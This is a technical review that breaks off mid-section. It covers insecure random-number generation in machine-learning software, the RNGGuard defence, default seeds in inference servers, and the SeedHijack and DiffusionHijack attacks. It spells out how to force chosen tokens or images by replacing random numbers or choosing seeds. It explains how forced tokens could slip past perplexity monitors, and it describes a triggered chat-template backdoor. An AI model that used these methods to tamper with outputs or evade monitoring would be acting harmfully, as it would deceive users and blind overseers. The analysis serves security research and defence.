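JAX requires an explicit seed so that users can reproduce their results. Prabhu and colleagues object that this leaves security to people who may know little about it.

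The survey also covers libraries for differential privacy, a method that hides individual records by adding random noise. These libraries need unpredictable numbers more than most software does, but only two of them offer them. One is Opacus, which builds on PyTorch and uses an ordinary PRNG unless the user turns on its secure mode. That mode depends on torchcsprng, an extension that nobody has updated since 2021. The released version no longer works with current versions of PyTorch, so Prabhu and colleagues had to build it from source for their experiments.

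Few libraries check the quality of their random numbers. Most test that the same seed gives the same output, but a tampered generator would easily pass that test. In code that machine-learning functions use, only JAX Privacy and, for a few distributions, TensorFlow test statistically whether the numbers follow the intended distribution.

### Seed sources, dependencies and frameworks

Prabhu and colleagues divide attacks by the part of the software they target, which can be the seed source, a library the framework depends on, or the framework itself. In each case, an attacker may exploit an existing weakness or plant one through a supply-chain attack.

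In federated learning, many clients train a model on their own data and send updates to a server. The server combines the updates and adds noise so that no client can work out another's data from the result. TensorFlow Federated takes the seed for this noise from the server's clock and increases it predictably each round. A malicious client that can estimate the server's start time to within 10 seconds has 10 million possible values to try at microsecond precision, or about 23 bits. It can try them all offline, reconstruct the noise and subtract it. A client that knew only the day the server started would have about 36 bits to search.

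Prabhu and colleagues describe this attack but don't carry it out or explain how the client would recognise the correct seed. Presumably, subtracting noise generated from the correct seed would leave much smaller or more regular updates, round after round.

Dahiya and colleagues' attack changes NumPy, a dependency, and leaves the classifier's own code alone. Large frameworks have many dependencies that an attacker could change in the same way. JAX relies on a compiler called XLA for its generators, and XLA relies on low-level TensorFlow functions. TensorFlow uses the same functions, along with the C++ standard library, to get seeds from the operating system's source of randomness. A change at any of these levels affects everything above it.

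An attacker who controls the framework can change the generator and the functions that use its numbers. Prabhu and colleagues cite an earlier attack that altered the code for dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network, and made a model less accurate on chosen classes. This kind of control is the most powerful but also the easiest to notice. For text generation, it can amount to sampler access, because the framework computes the token probabilities as well as the random numbers.

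Prabhu and colleagues also checked whether an existing audit tool would notice an insecure generator. Differential privacy requires that for any two datasets $a$ and $a'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$P\big(M(a)\in S\big)\le e^{\epsilon}\,P\big(M(a')\in S\big)+\delta ,$$

where $M$ is the program that adds the noise and smaller values of $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ mean stronger privacy. The tool, DeltaSiege, searches for outputs that break this limit. Prabhu and colleagues ran it on Opacus ten times at each of six privacy settings, with protection against a known leak through rounding errors. It reported violations in 36 of 60 runs with a CSPRNG and in 32 of 60 with an ordinary PRNG. Without the rounding protection, the counts were 59 and 60.

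The tool could not distinguish the generators because both produce noise with practically the same distribution. The formula assumes the noise is random to the attacker, so it does not cover an attacker who knows the seed.

### How RNGGuard replaces insecure calls

Prabhu and colleagues proposed a defence called RNGGuard and built it for PyTorch. It finds where a library uses random numbers and replaces the insecure uses while the program runs.

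1. The developers list the library's basic random functions. For PyTorch, these include torch.rand for uniform numbers, torch.randn and torch.normal for normal ones, torch.randint for whole numbers and torch.randperm for random orderings. A code-analysis program, CodeQL, then finds every function that calls them directly or through other functions.
2. Each use gets a policy that sets the expected distribution and the kind of generator it needs. Noise for differential privacy requires a CSPRNG. Other uses need only a safe seed.
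3. The user imports RNGGuard at the top of a script, before PyTorch. Python keeps one copy of each imported module in memory, so RNGGuard can replace PyTorch's functions there without changing any files. If a call doesn't specify a generator, RNGGuard supplies one with a seed from /dev/urandom. It substitutes a CSPRNG where the policy demands it.
4. In an optional "dynamic" mode, RNGGuard also tests the numbers, in samples of 100. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for continuous distributions and Pearson's chi-square test for discrete ones, and warns the user if the p-value is below 0.01.

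Without the tests, RNGGuard added 0.007 to 0.009 milliseconds to a call that generates 1,000 numbers, an increase of 28% to 112% because the original calls are so fast. In ordinary training, one pass through the data took 22 seconds instead of 15. In training with differential privacy, which is already slower, the increase was 16.5%.

The statistical tests cost far more. Ordinary training took 132 seconds with them. For training with differential privacy, Prabhu and colleagues tried to reduce the cost by running the tests alongside the training and by testing only some of the numbers:

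| Testing during private training | Time for one pass |
|---|---|
| No RNGGuard | 55 seconds |
| All numbers, training waits for the result | 571 seconds |
| All numbers, training continues meanwhile | 374 seconds |
| Every tenth sequence, training continues meanwhile | 108 seconds |

RNGGuard was tested on a PyTorch function that had been changed to draw a network's starting weights from a uniform distribution instead of a normal one. RNGGuard detected the change both because the function no longer called the right underlying function and because its numbers failed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. After RNGGuard restored the function, training reached 21.37% accuracy, compared with 21.09% for the original.

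A uniform distribution is easy to tell from a normal one, though, and a sample of 100 is small. The mild skewness attack of Dahiya and colleagues makes 40% of the numbers negative instead of 50%, a gap of 0.10 in the cumulative distribution. With 100 numbers, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives a p-value below 0.01 only when the gap is at least about 0.16, so it would usually miss the attack. Even a perfect generator would cause a false warning in about one test in a hundred, and a long training run involves many tests, so counting the warnings would be more informative than reacting to each one.

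RNGGuard's replacements are also only as trustworthy as the code beneath them. For uses that don't require a CSPRNG, RNGGuard gives PyTorch's own generator a better seed, which wouldn't help if someone had changed the generator's compiled code. Malicious Python code that runs after RNGGuard could presumably use the same language feature to replace the same functions again.

### From training to inference

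Most of the harms that Prabhu and colleagues list occur during training. The order of the examples, the starting weights and the parts of the network that dropout switches off no longer matter once the model is trained. A false robustness certificate has no direct counterpart in a model that generates text or images.

The weaknesses in seeding also affect inference, the stage at which a finished model produces outputs, because much of the software uses the same generators. Compromised dependencies are a danger at this stage too. An attacker who had altered PyTorch's normal distribution to spoil one model's training could use the same access to choose another model's initial noise.

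RNGGuard as tested would only partly protect generative models. Its list of basic functions includes torch.randn, which image programs can use to generate initial noise, but omits torch.multinomial and PyTorch's function for exponentially distributed numbers, which language-model software uses to pick tokens. It would therefore leave token sampling unprotected, although adding these functions should not be difficult.

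Repeatability is another problem for RNGGuard. According to PyTorch's documentation, users can repeat a result by setting the same seed again with torch.manual_seed. If RNGGuard supplies a fresh generator to every call that lacks one, that seed presumably no longer has any effect. If the program passes its own seeded generator, as image software often does, outputs remain repeatable, but any weak or known seed stays in use.

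### The seeds of inference servers

The programs that serve language models to users, which Prabhu and colleagues did not survey, vary widely in their default seeds. Several of these defaults are fixed numbers that anyone can look up.

vLLM starts with the seed 0 unless the operator chooses another value. vLLM's *Reproducibility* explains that this sets the random state of each worker process, so results stay consistent between runs even at temperatures above zero. The older engine, V0, left the seed unset and gave different results on each run. In the current engine, V1, operators can change the seed but cannot leave it unset. The developers' reason is that workers must pick the same tokens, for instance in speculative decoding, where a quick method proposes tokens and the main model checks them. The workers must therefore share a seed, but it doesn't have to be public, because the program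 could draw a random one at startup and send it to all of them.

An observer who knows that a server uses the default seed doesn't need to search for it, but still has to work out which random numbers went to which request. In vLLM's *sampling params*, individual requests have no seed by default. For performance reasons, vLLM also does not guarantee reproducible results by default. The easiest targets are probably a server with a single user shortly after a restart and a script that works through a known list of prompts.

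SGLang, another program for serving language models, has no fixed default for its main seed. It picks a number at startup, but that number may not stay secret. In an example from June 2026 in SGLang's documentation, a server started without a chosen seed returned its complete settings, including the seed 351313499, in response to a simple web request. The server had no access key and accepted connections from other computers. By default, SGLang accepts connections only from the computer on which it runs, so the leak matters mainly when an operator opens the server to a network without restricting access to these settings.

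SGLang also has an optional deterministic mode, which uses 42 as the seed for picking tokens in every request that doesn't specify one. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, the same prompt then always gets the same answer, even at a temperature of 0.8. GPUs normally add numbers in a different order when they process more requests at once, and the different rounding can change a token. The deterministic mode keeps the order the same, which removes a source of variation that would otherwise hinder an attacker. Its developers wanted the mode mainly for testing and reinforcement learning, where researchers need repeatable samples. LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, puts the average slowdown at about 34% in its announcement, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

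Someone with the same model, software and hardware could therefore compute the server's answer to any prompt they know, without seeing any of its outputs. They could also try different wordings in private until one produced the answer they wanted, then send only that wording to the server.

Lower-level code can also have fixed defaults. The token-sampling function in NVIDIA's runtime for language models on small devices uses the Philox generator with a seed of 42 and a counter offset of 0 unless the calling program supplies other values. A program that did not advance the offset would use the same random numbers for every token.

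Modular's inference software has a safer default. If a request has no seed, *SamplingParams* assigns a random one from a cryptographically secure source. Users who want to repeat an answer can still set the seed themselves.

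## Forcing tokens from a language model, May 2026

An unpredictable seed gives no protection if malicious code replaces the random numbers just before the sampler uses them. On 8 May 2026, You and colleagues released SeedHijack, an attack of this kind that forces the model to produce text of the attacker's choice, token by token. The attack assumes access to the sampler, which makes success almost certain but also raises the question of why an attacker with so much access would bother with the random numbers.

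### Choosing the random number

SeedHijack targets inverse-transform sampling. Write $p_t$ for the probability of token $t$, and $F(t)$ for the combined probability of the first $t$ tokens. The target token $t^*$ then has the interval from $F(t^*-1)$ to $F(t^*)$, and the attack returns its midpoint as the uniform random number:

$$u^*=F(t^*-1)+\frac{p_{t^*}}{2}.$$

In the cat example, "roof" is the fourth token. The three tokens before it have a combined probability of 0.95 and "roof" has 0.05, so $u^* = 0.95 + 0.025 = 0.975$. To get "sofa", the attack would return 0.65.

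In exact arithmetic, any number inside the interval would work, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, and a much narrower interval may contain none of them. The midpoint is as far as possible from both edges. You, Yang and colleagues also exclude every token with a probability below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ and state that the attack succeeds with probability 1 above this limit (*Supplementary Methods*). This holds only if the attack code and the sampler add up the probabilities in the same way. Otherwise, rounding over tens of thousands of tokens could shift the edges by more than the width of the narrowest intervals.

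Before it returns $u^*$, the attack also predicts MT19937's next output from the generator's internal state. This step is unnecessary, because the attack discards the prediction.

### The experiments

The largest set of trials, 540 out of 1,260, used GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. You et al. combined three temperatures (0.7, 1.0 and 1.5) with three top-p values (0.9, 0.95 and 1.0) and ran 20 prompts with three seeds at each of the nine settings. In each trial, the attack had to force a text of several tokens, and the trial failed if a single token was wrong.

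They then tested four aligned models, which developers had trained further to shape their answers. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains it towards answers that people prefer. Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. They ran 180 trials at three settings on each of the four models.

| Model | Further training | Successful trials |
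|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | None | 538 of 540 |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | SFT and RLHF | 180 of 180 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Distillation of reasoning | 180 of 180 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | SFT and RLHF | 180 of 180 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distillation of reasoning | 180 of 180 |

These results follow almost entirely from the design. An inverse-transform sampler must pick the target token when it receives a number from that token's interval, so the trials mainly confirm that the attack code has no serious bugs.

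The evidence is also weaker than the number of trials suggests. Once the attack supplies every random number, the seed should have no effect on the forced tokens, so the 540 trials on GPT-2 amount to about 180 different computations, each run three times. If the forced text starts with the first token, any failure should occur in all three runs, and the total number of failures should be a multiple of three. There were two failures, which suggests that something other than the seed varied between the runs, perhaps the rounding on the GPU.

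You and colleagues tested models with up to 7 billion parameters. They acknowledge that they have not tried models with 70 billion or more, whose sharper probabilities might affect the intervals. A sharper model gives unlikely tokens less probability, so more of them would fall below the limit.

### Why not edit the text directly?

An attacker whose code runs inside the program could replace a token after the sampler picks it, or rewrite the finished answer. Both methods are simpler than SeedHijack and also work when the program uses greedy decoding.

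SeedHijack is also more intrusive than its description as a change to a single function call suggests. A function that returns a uniform random number normally receives no probabilities, so the malicious version has to get them from elsewhere in the program. PyTorch's torch.multinomial already takes the probabilities and returns the selected token, so someone who replaced that function could return the target token directly and would not need $u^*$.

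You and colleagues justify this indirect attack by its stealth. The tokenizer, the model's computation and the later processing of the text all stay the same, so inspecting the weights or logits reveals nothing wrong. *DiFR* supports this point. Some verification methods take fingerprints of a model's internal activations while it produces a text. According to *DiFR*, these fingerprints cannot verify the sampling, because a dishonest provider could write any text, run the model over it and submit valid fingerprints.

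*DiFR* describes a bug in Anthropic's service that systematically kept the most likely tokens from being sampled. The bug went undetected for weeks, although it put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts and caused obvious syntax errors in code.

But replacing the token right after sampling would also leave the weights, logits and activations unchanged. SeedHijack has an advantage only if the defender checks the sampling code but not the random number function it calls. It also guarantees that the sampler could have picked every forced token, whereas an attacker who edits tokens directly has to check this.

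You and colleagues list the need for supply-chain access as a limitation, but argue that supply-chain attacks are realistic. They cite the compromise of SolarWinds software that reached US government agencies in 2020 and the backdoor discovered in 2024 in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. Both cases show that attackers can get malicious code into trusted software, but not that they would then target the random numbers.

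A practical attack would also need a trigger. SeedHijack was active throughout every experiment, and a server that gave every user the attacker's text would soon attract attention. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes a supply-chain attack that has a trigger and needs much less access. A chat template is a small program, shipped in the same file as the model, that turns a conversation into the sequence of tokens the model reads. The attacker adds fewer than ten lines to the template that respond to a trigger phrase, then republishes the file with the weights unchanged. The attack requires no malicious code in the victim's inference software. Unlike SeedHijack, which sets the exact words of the output, the template can only change what the model reads, and the model may not respond as the attacker hoped.

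### Tokens the attack cannot force

In the cat example, top-p with p = 0.9 removes "roof" and rescales the intervals of the other three tokens to fill the range from 0 to 1. The attack's number for "roof", 0.975, then selects "floor", and no other value of $u$ can select "roof".

Six of the nine settings for GPT-2 used a top-p below 1. Since 538 of 540 trials succeeded, either nearly all the target tokens must have passed the top-p filter, or the sampler must not have filtered the probabilities that the attack used. If the tokens passed the filter, the forced texts must have been fairly natural continuations of the prompts, and the success rate is little evidence of how well the attack works on arbitrary texts.

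A lower temperature also narrows the choice. If one token has nearly all the probability, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 reduces another token's probability from 10⁻⁶ to about 3 × 10⁻⁹, well below the researchers' limit. When the filters leave only one token, llama.cpp skips the random draw, so the attack code doesn't run.

Long texts are the hardest to force. If each token of a 20-token sentence had a 90% chance of surviving the filter, the whole sentence would survive only 12% of the time. An attacker who can see the probabilities could reword the sentence as the model generates it, or wait for a place where the next word fits. Short changes are more practical. A "not" in a medical answer or a different digit in a payment may be enough, and both are often among the tokens that survive.

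### What alignment can and cannot prevent

You et al. conclude from the 720 successful trials that alignment gives no protection. This is true in the sense that alignment training changes the probabilities, and the attack acts after the model has computed them. The training was never meant to stop malicious code in the same program.

Alignment training can still matter when a filter is on, because it can make the first token of a harmful answer so unlikely that the filter removes it. Suppose a model starts its answer to a harmful request with "Sorry" 99.9% of the time and with "Sure" 0.05% of the time. Without a filter, "Sure" has an interval of width 0.0005, and the attack can easily force it. With top-p at 0.9, "Sorry" is the only token left.

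The success criterion also doesn't cover what happens after the forced text. A model forced to write "Sure" might go on to comply or might return to a refusal, and a count of matching tokens doesn't distinguish the two. The attacker can avoid this uncertainty by forcing every token, but then has to write the whole answer in advance and so learns nothing from the model. The attacker can still deceive a user who trusts the model, or make it look as if the developer's model produces harmful text.

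The experiments also cover a narrow range of models. Three of the four have Qwen in their names, and two were further trained by distillation meant to teach reasoning. The results support the general argument about probabilities, but on their own they would be weak evidence for a claim about all alignment methods.

### Whether unusual tokens give the attack away

Forced tokens leave a trace in the text if the model assigned them a low probability. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁶ has a surprisal of about 20 bits. Monitoring software often measures perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token. You et al. claim that such monitoring fails to detect their attack.

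Whether it does depends on how many tokens the attacker forces, how unlikely they are, and how much text the monitor averages over. The next table assumes a 500-token answer with an average surprisal of 1 bit, into which the attacker forces tokens that each have a probability of 10⁻⁶.

| Forced tokens | Perplexity of the whole answer | Perplexity of the 20 tokens around them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 |
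| 1 | 2.05 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 2.6 | about 1,400 |

A monitor that averages over the whole answer would miss one forced token and might miss ten. A monitor that looks at short stretches would easily detect the ten but could still miss the single token, because normal sampling also produces rare tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so those with a probability of 10⁻⁶ or less could in theory have a combined probability of up to 5%.

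More probable forced tokens are harder to detect individually, but a run of them is noticeable. "Roof", at 5%, has a surprisal of 4.3 bits, which is unremarkable. If five tokens in a row are forced, each with a probability of 5%, the same sequence would occur by chance only once in 3.2 million attempts.

To detect any of this, the defender must recompute the probabilities with the same model, prompt and settings. As a baseline for its own method, *DiFR* uses a test of this kind that measures the average surprisal of the tokens under a trusted copy of the model. It also describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that needs only the prompts and the trusted copy. For each prompt, the defender gets one answer from the suspect service and typically 100 from the copy, then checks whether the ranks of the service's tokens follow the expected distribution. Neither test requires the seed.

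Both tests should detect SeedHijack as evaluated, which interferes with every answer, unless its texts closely resemble what the model would have written anyway. They would probably miss an attack that replaces one word with a plausible alternative in every thousandth answer. Replaying the sampling from a recorded seed is a stricter check, because it can expose a single changed token.

### Forcing a token in vLLM

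The SeedHijack paper gives MT19937 as the default generator of PyTorch and vLLM. This is true of PyTorch only on CPUs. On NVIDIA GPUs, PyTorch uses Philox, as the *Generator* page of its documentation confirms. vLLM also uses Philox.

The error about the generator matters little to the attack, which replaces the random numbers whatever their source. The sampling method matters more. *DiFR* states that most modern inference engines use the Gumbel-max form of the exponential trick, which has no single number $u$ to replace.

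This also casts doubt on the experimental setup. You et al. ran PyTorch 2.1.0 and Transformers 4.35.2 on a consumer GPU. Transformers samples with the exponential trick, so the researchers must have added their own inverse-transform sampler or changed the library's sampler. The experiments therefore don't show that SeedHijack works on an unmodified copy of Transformers.

Under the exponential trick, the attacker has to make the target's ratio $p/q$ the largest. The target $t^*$ wins if its exponential number satisfies

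$$q_{t^*}<p_{t^*}\,\min_{j\neq t^*}\frac{q_j}{p_j}.$$

In the earlier cat example, the draws were 1.9 for "mat", 0.8 for "sofa", 0.2 for "floor" and 1.1 for "roof". The smallest $q_j/p_j$ among the tokens other than "roof" is 0.2/0.15, or 1.33, for "floor". "Roof" is chosen if its draw is below 0.05 × 1.33 = 0.067, so the attacker can force it by lowering that draw from 1.1 to 0.06 and leaving the other three unchanged.

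This attack is in one way easier than SeedHijack, because an attacker needs only access to the generator to enter a tiny number for the target token. vLLM's standard PyTorch routine makes it easier still, because it puts the tokens back in their original order after filtering, so each position in the row of random numbers always belongs to the same token. The attack cannot force tokens that were filtered out, because their probability is zero.

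A tiny number need not look suspicious. Qwen3 8B has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, and in a row of exponential random numbers, one for each token, the smallest is below 10⁻⁶ about one time in seven. The attacker's main difficulty is knowing when to act. vLLM generates the numbers for all unseeded requests in one call, and the random number function doesn't receive information about which row belongs to which user or what the user asked. Without further access, the attacker would be forcing words into conversations without knowing whose they were or what they were about.

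### Samplers that hide the random numbers

In other configurations, the random numbers never pass through Python code, where an attacker could most easily change them. For instance, the FlashInfer routine that vLLM can use on NVIDIA GPUs draws them in its own compiled code.

On most CPUs, vLLM normally draws a whole number below 2³¹ for each request at each step, and a compiled routine uses it to seed the noise for every token. An attacker who can replace this number can choose from only about 2.1 billion seeds, but that is probably enough. The noise doesn't depend on the model's probabilities, so the attacker can search in advance for a seed that favours a particular token. The best of 10 million seeds should give that token an exponentially distributed noise value of around 10⁻⁷. A token with a probability of 0.001 would then be chosen 99.99% of the time, provided the routine calculates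 the noise precisely enough.

Ruiz, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *FlashSampling*, go further and merge sampling with the model's last matrix multiplication. Their GPU routine computes the logits for one part of the vocabulary at a time, adds Gumbel noise on the chip, and keeps only the best candidate from each part. A second step picks the best of these candidates. The routine never computes the probabilities and never stores the full list of logits in the GPU's main memory. SeedHijack would have neither the intervals it needs nor a uniform number to replace.

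Ruiz and colleagues designed their method for speed, and it cut the time per token in vLLM by up to 10%. Any security benefit is incidental and incomplete. The routine still takes its random key from outside, so an attacker could try to choose a favourable key. An attacker who can replace the compiled routine can make it return any token.

Users who set their own seeds in vLLM create another vulnerability. *Break Step* found that the exponential numbers for a seeded request depend only on the seed, the step and the token's number in the vocabulary. With the seed 42, the exponential numbers for the first 32,000 tokens were identical whether the vocabulary had 32,000 entries or 256,000. An attacker can therefore work out which token numbers a seed makes more likely without knowing which model the victim runs, although the same token number may stand for different words in different models.

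An attacker who wants three particular tokens at the first three steps can look for a seed that gives each of them an exponential number below 0.01. About one seed in a million does. If each token has a probability of 0.05 at its step, the model writes all three at least 57% of the time, compared with 0.0125% for a random seed. The attack requires only seed access, with no malicious code on the victim's computer. It works only for very short phrases, because each additional token makes a suitable seed about 100 times rarer.

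### Later work by the same group

Six days after SeedHijack, You and colleagues released DiffusionHijack, which applies the idea to images. *Blind PRNG Hijacking* (2026), released on 27 May with the same lead author, deals with watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that identify a text as machine-made. It credits SeedHijack with being the first to show that manipulated random numbers can inject exact tokens without changing the logits, and repeats that a hardware QRNG stopped the attack.

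The follow-up, *Blind PRNG Hijacking*, also makes the stealth of the original look less certain. It lists as new that its outputs have to get past a set of statistical detectors, whereas injected text had to pass only "a single behavioral check".

No one outside the group appears to have published a replication or a detailed critique by early December 2026. The researchers had promised to release the source code and trial records when the paper was formally published. An independent test on unmodified copies of vLLM and Transformers would be more informative than further trials with an inverse-transform sampler, where the outcome is hardly in doubt.

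## Forcing images from a diffusion model, May 2026

A diffusion model is easier to attack than a language model for someone who can replace the random numbers but can't see the model's calculations, because at $\eta=0$ the initial noise is the only random input. In mid-May 2026, You, Zheng and colleagues released DiffusionHijack, which uses this to control Stable Diffusion's images. They claim that it forces pixel-perfect copies of any content the attacker chooses. Their experiments show only that the attacker can make the model repeat a picture it has already generated from the same prompt.

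### A saved tensor or a fixed seed

You et al. carried out the attack in two ways. In the fixed-tensor variant, malicious code makes the function that draws normally distributed numbers return a tensor the attacker saved earlier. For a 512-by-512 image, this tensor is only about 65 kilobytes. The attacker needs a separate tensor for each image size, because the size of the noise depends on it.

In the seeded-generator variant, the malicious code leaves that function unchanged but makes it use a PRNG with a seed the attacker chose, so the attacker has to store only one number.

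Either change takes a few lines of code. The researchers used Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for running diffusion models. According to the *Diffusers documentation*, a single function creates all the random tensors in the image program, so an attacker only has to tamper with that function.

The two variants differ when $\eta$ is above 0. In the earlier example with a single entry of the tensor, the sampler would add fresh noise with a strength of 0.194 at $\eta=0.5$ and 0.077 at $\eta=0.2$. An attacker who replaces only the initial noise doesn't control this later noise, so the image changes from run to run. Seeding the generator also fixes the later noise, because the generator supplies the noise for every step. Using a saved tensor for every step would have the same effect and take about 3 megabytes of storage for 50 steps.

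### How SSIM compares two images

You and colleagues measured their success with SSIM, the structural similarity index. It compares two images patch by patch and averages the results. For patches $x$ and $y$ at the same position, the score is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average brightness, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. If both patches have the same brightness and contrast, the score is roughly the correlation between their pixels.

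A score of 1 means the images are identical, and *DSSIM* (2022) gives the full range as −1 to 1. You et al. give the range as 0 to 1, but *Understanding SSIM* (2020) shows that even a simple gradient and its mirror image can score below 0. This mistake doesn't affect You et al.'s results.

SSIM is sensitive to position. If a cat moves between two photographs, they can score lower than photographs of two different animals in the same pose.

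### When the attacker knows the prompt

In the main experiment, the researchers ran each of ten prompts ten times with 50 denoising steps, for 100 trials per condition. The table gives the average SSIM between images generated with and without the attack.

| Model | $\eta$ | With the attack | Without the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.186 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.179 |
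| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.000 | 0.182 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.185 |
| SDXL | 0 | 1.000 | 0.400 |

The rows with $\eta$ above 0 used the seeded generator. You and colleagues did not test $\eta=1$, but the same reasoning should apply there.

They attribute SDXL's higher baseline to the model's greater structural consistency. Image size may also contribute. SDXL's images were 1,024 pixels wide instead of 512, but SSIM used patches of 11 by 11 pixels for both, so each patch covered a smaller and probably smoother part of an SDXL image.

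The perfect scores are unsurprising because the program is deterministic, and Diffusers offers this kind of repetition as an ordinary feature. The researchers ran ten calculations ten times each to get the 100 trials in each condition.

The experiments also all ran on one workstation with one graphics card. A real attacker would choose the noise on their own computer and use it on the victim's. Hugging Face warns that even an identical seed doesn't guarantee identical results, and in older documentation it told users of some complex image programs not to expect similar results on different GPUs or versions of PyTorch. With Stable Diffusion, the picture would probably still look much the same, but the experiments don't show that it would match pixel for pixel.

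An attacker could realistically know the prompt in some cases. A shop might generate all its product pictures from a fixed template, or a tutorial might supply a prompt. The attacker can run that prompt thousands of times in advance, pick the picture they want and save the noise that produced it. You et al. also report that nearly all images with an unsafe target got past Stable Diffusion's safety checker. But the "cosine distance" of 2.2 to 2.6 that they give as supporting evidence is impossible, since the maximum is 2.

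### When the attacker doesn't know the prompt

If the victim can type anything, the attacker has to choose the noise without knowing what the model will be asked to draw. How much control remains depends on the guidance scale $w$, a setting that determines how strongly the prompt affects the image. At each step, the network estimates the noise once with the prompt $c$ and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and the sampler combines the two estimates:

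$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)+w\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big).$$

Suppose the estimate for one entry is 0.4 without the prompt and 0.6 with it. At $w=1$, the sampler uses 0.6. At $w=7.5$, the value in the main experiment, it uses 0.4 + 7.5 × 0.2 = 1.9, which exaggerates the effect of the prompt.

You et al. tested this case on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 100 pairs of prompts at each of three guidance scales. They compared the results with images generated from unpredictable noise.

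| Guidance scale | SSIM with the same noise | SSIM with unpredictable noise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.279 | 0.066 | 0.213 |
| 3.0 | 0.256 | 0.091 | 0.165 |
| 7.5 | 0.222 | 0.109 | 0.113 |

The fixed noise made the images more alike at every setting, but the difference fell by almost half between the lowest and the highest scale. Even the best score, 0.279, is far from that of a copy. In the main experiment, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.179 at a scale of 7.5 without an attack, when only the noise changed. Images made from the attacker's noise with different prompts were therefore only slightly more alike than those a normal user gets by repeating one prompt.

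You et al. acknowledge that this version of the attack achieves only moderate similarity. That is hard to reconcile with their statement that the attack works independently of the user's prompt.

As with a chosen seed, the attacker can still influence mostly the layout. In an example from *A Noise is Worth Diffusion Guidance* (2024), guidance let the model depart from the layout in the noise and generate a laptop instead. This helps explain why the attacker's influence shrinks as the guidance scale rises.

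Layout can matter, though. *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024) tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 on prompts for four objects of the same kind against various backgrounds. One seed, which tended to spread the objects along a diagonal, gave a correct picture in 14 of 16 cases. Another, which often squeezed them into very small areas, did so in only 3. An attacker who wanted to make a service look unreliable could supply noise like the second seed's without knowing any user's prompt.

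### Finding noise for a chosen picture

Repeating a picture is easy because the attacker already has its noise. If the attacker wants a picture from somewhere else, such as a company's logo or a photograph of a politician, they first have to find noise that the model will turn into it. The main experiment by You et al. doesn't test this.

An attacker cannot force the model to produce an exact copy of an arbitrary picture, only something close to it. A 512-by-512 colour image consists of 786,432 numbers, but its initial noise consists of only 16,384, so for any given prompt the model can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible images.

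An attacker with seed access can generate many images and keep the best, but this is a hopeless way to produce a particular photograph, even without the limit of 4.3 billion seeds.

A more direct method, inversion, runs the sampler backwards from the picture to the noise. Rearranging the DDIM step for $\eta=0$ gives

$$x_t=\sqrt{\frac{\alpha_t}{\alpha_{t-1}}}\;x_{t-1}+\left(\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}-\sqrt{\frac{\alpha_t}{\alpha_{t-1}}}\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\right)\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c).$$

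Because $x_t$ appears on both sides of the equation, the attacker needs the network's estimate at $x_t$ to calculate $x_t$ itself. Simple DDIM inversion uses the estimate at $x_{t-1}$ instead, which introduces a small error.

In the single-entry example, a value of 1.0 and a noise estimate of 0.6 led to 0.997 at the next step. Going backwards from 0.997 with the correct estimate of 0.6 returns 1.0. If the network's estimate at 0.997 is 0.5 instead, the result is 0.965, an error of 0.035. The attacker can then put 0.965 into the network and use the new estimate to step back from 0.997 again. If that estimate is 0.59, the result is 0.996. This repeated correction, called fixed-point iteration, often gets close to the right answer but sometimes moves away from it. Any remaining error carries over into the next step.

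*An Iteration-Free Fixed-Point Estimator for Diffusion Inversion* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests several inversion methods on real photographs, using each photograph's caption as the prompt. With Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2,298 photographs, simple DDIM inversion reached an SSIM of 0.62 and the paper's own method reached 0.73. With SDXL and 4,498 photographs from another collection, the scores were 0.78 and 0.85. The copies are recognisable but have visible errors. These tests used a guidance scale of 1.0, which makes inversion much easier than the 7.5 used in DiffusionHijack's main experiment.

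At high guidance, inversion can fail even for images the model made itself, for which the right noise certainly exists. Zeng, Hosoya and colleagues (2026), in *When Does High-CFG Diffusion Inversion Fail?*, generated 7,000 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4 at a guidance scale of 7, from 700 prompts and ten noise tensors. They then tried to recover the noise by fixed-point iteration and regenerated each image from the result. They measured the match in decibels (dB), where 20 dB means a typical error of a tenth of the full range of pixel values and 40 dB means a hundredth.

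The results ranged from 6 dB, where the typical error is half the full range, to a nearly perfect 70 dB. They varied greatly with the subject of the picture. In a test with 14 subjects in various settings, pictures of dogs averaged 48 dB and pictures of squirrels 15 dB. For some prompts, the outcome depended on the noise. Two images of "a plant against a wall" scored 8.6 and 64.5 dB, although the prompt pushed the sampler about equally hard both times.

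Zeng and colleagues started from the exact compressed image in the model's memory. An attacker with an outside picture would have to compress it first, which adds another error.

Some remedies require control over more than the noise:

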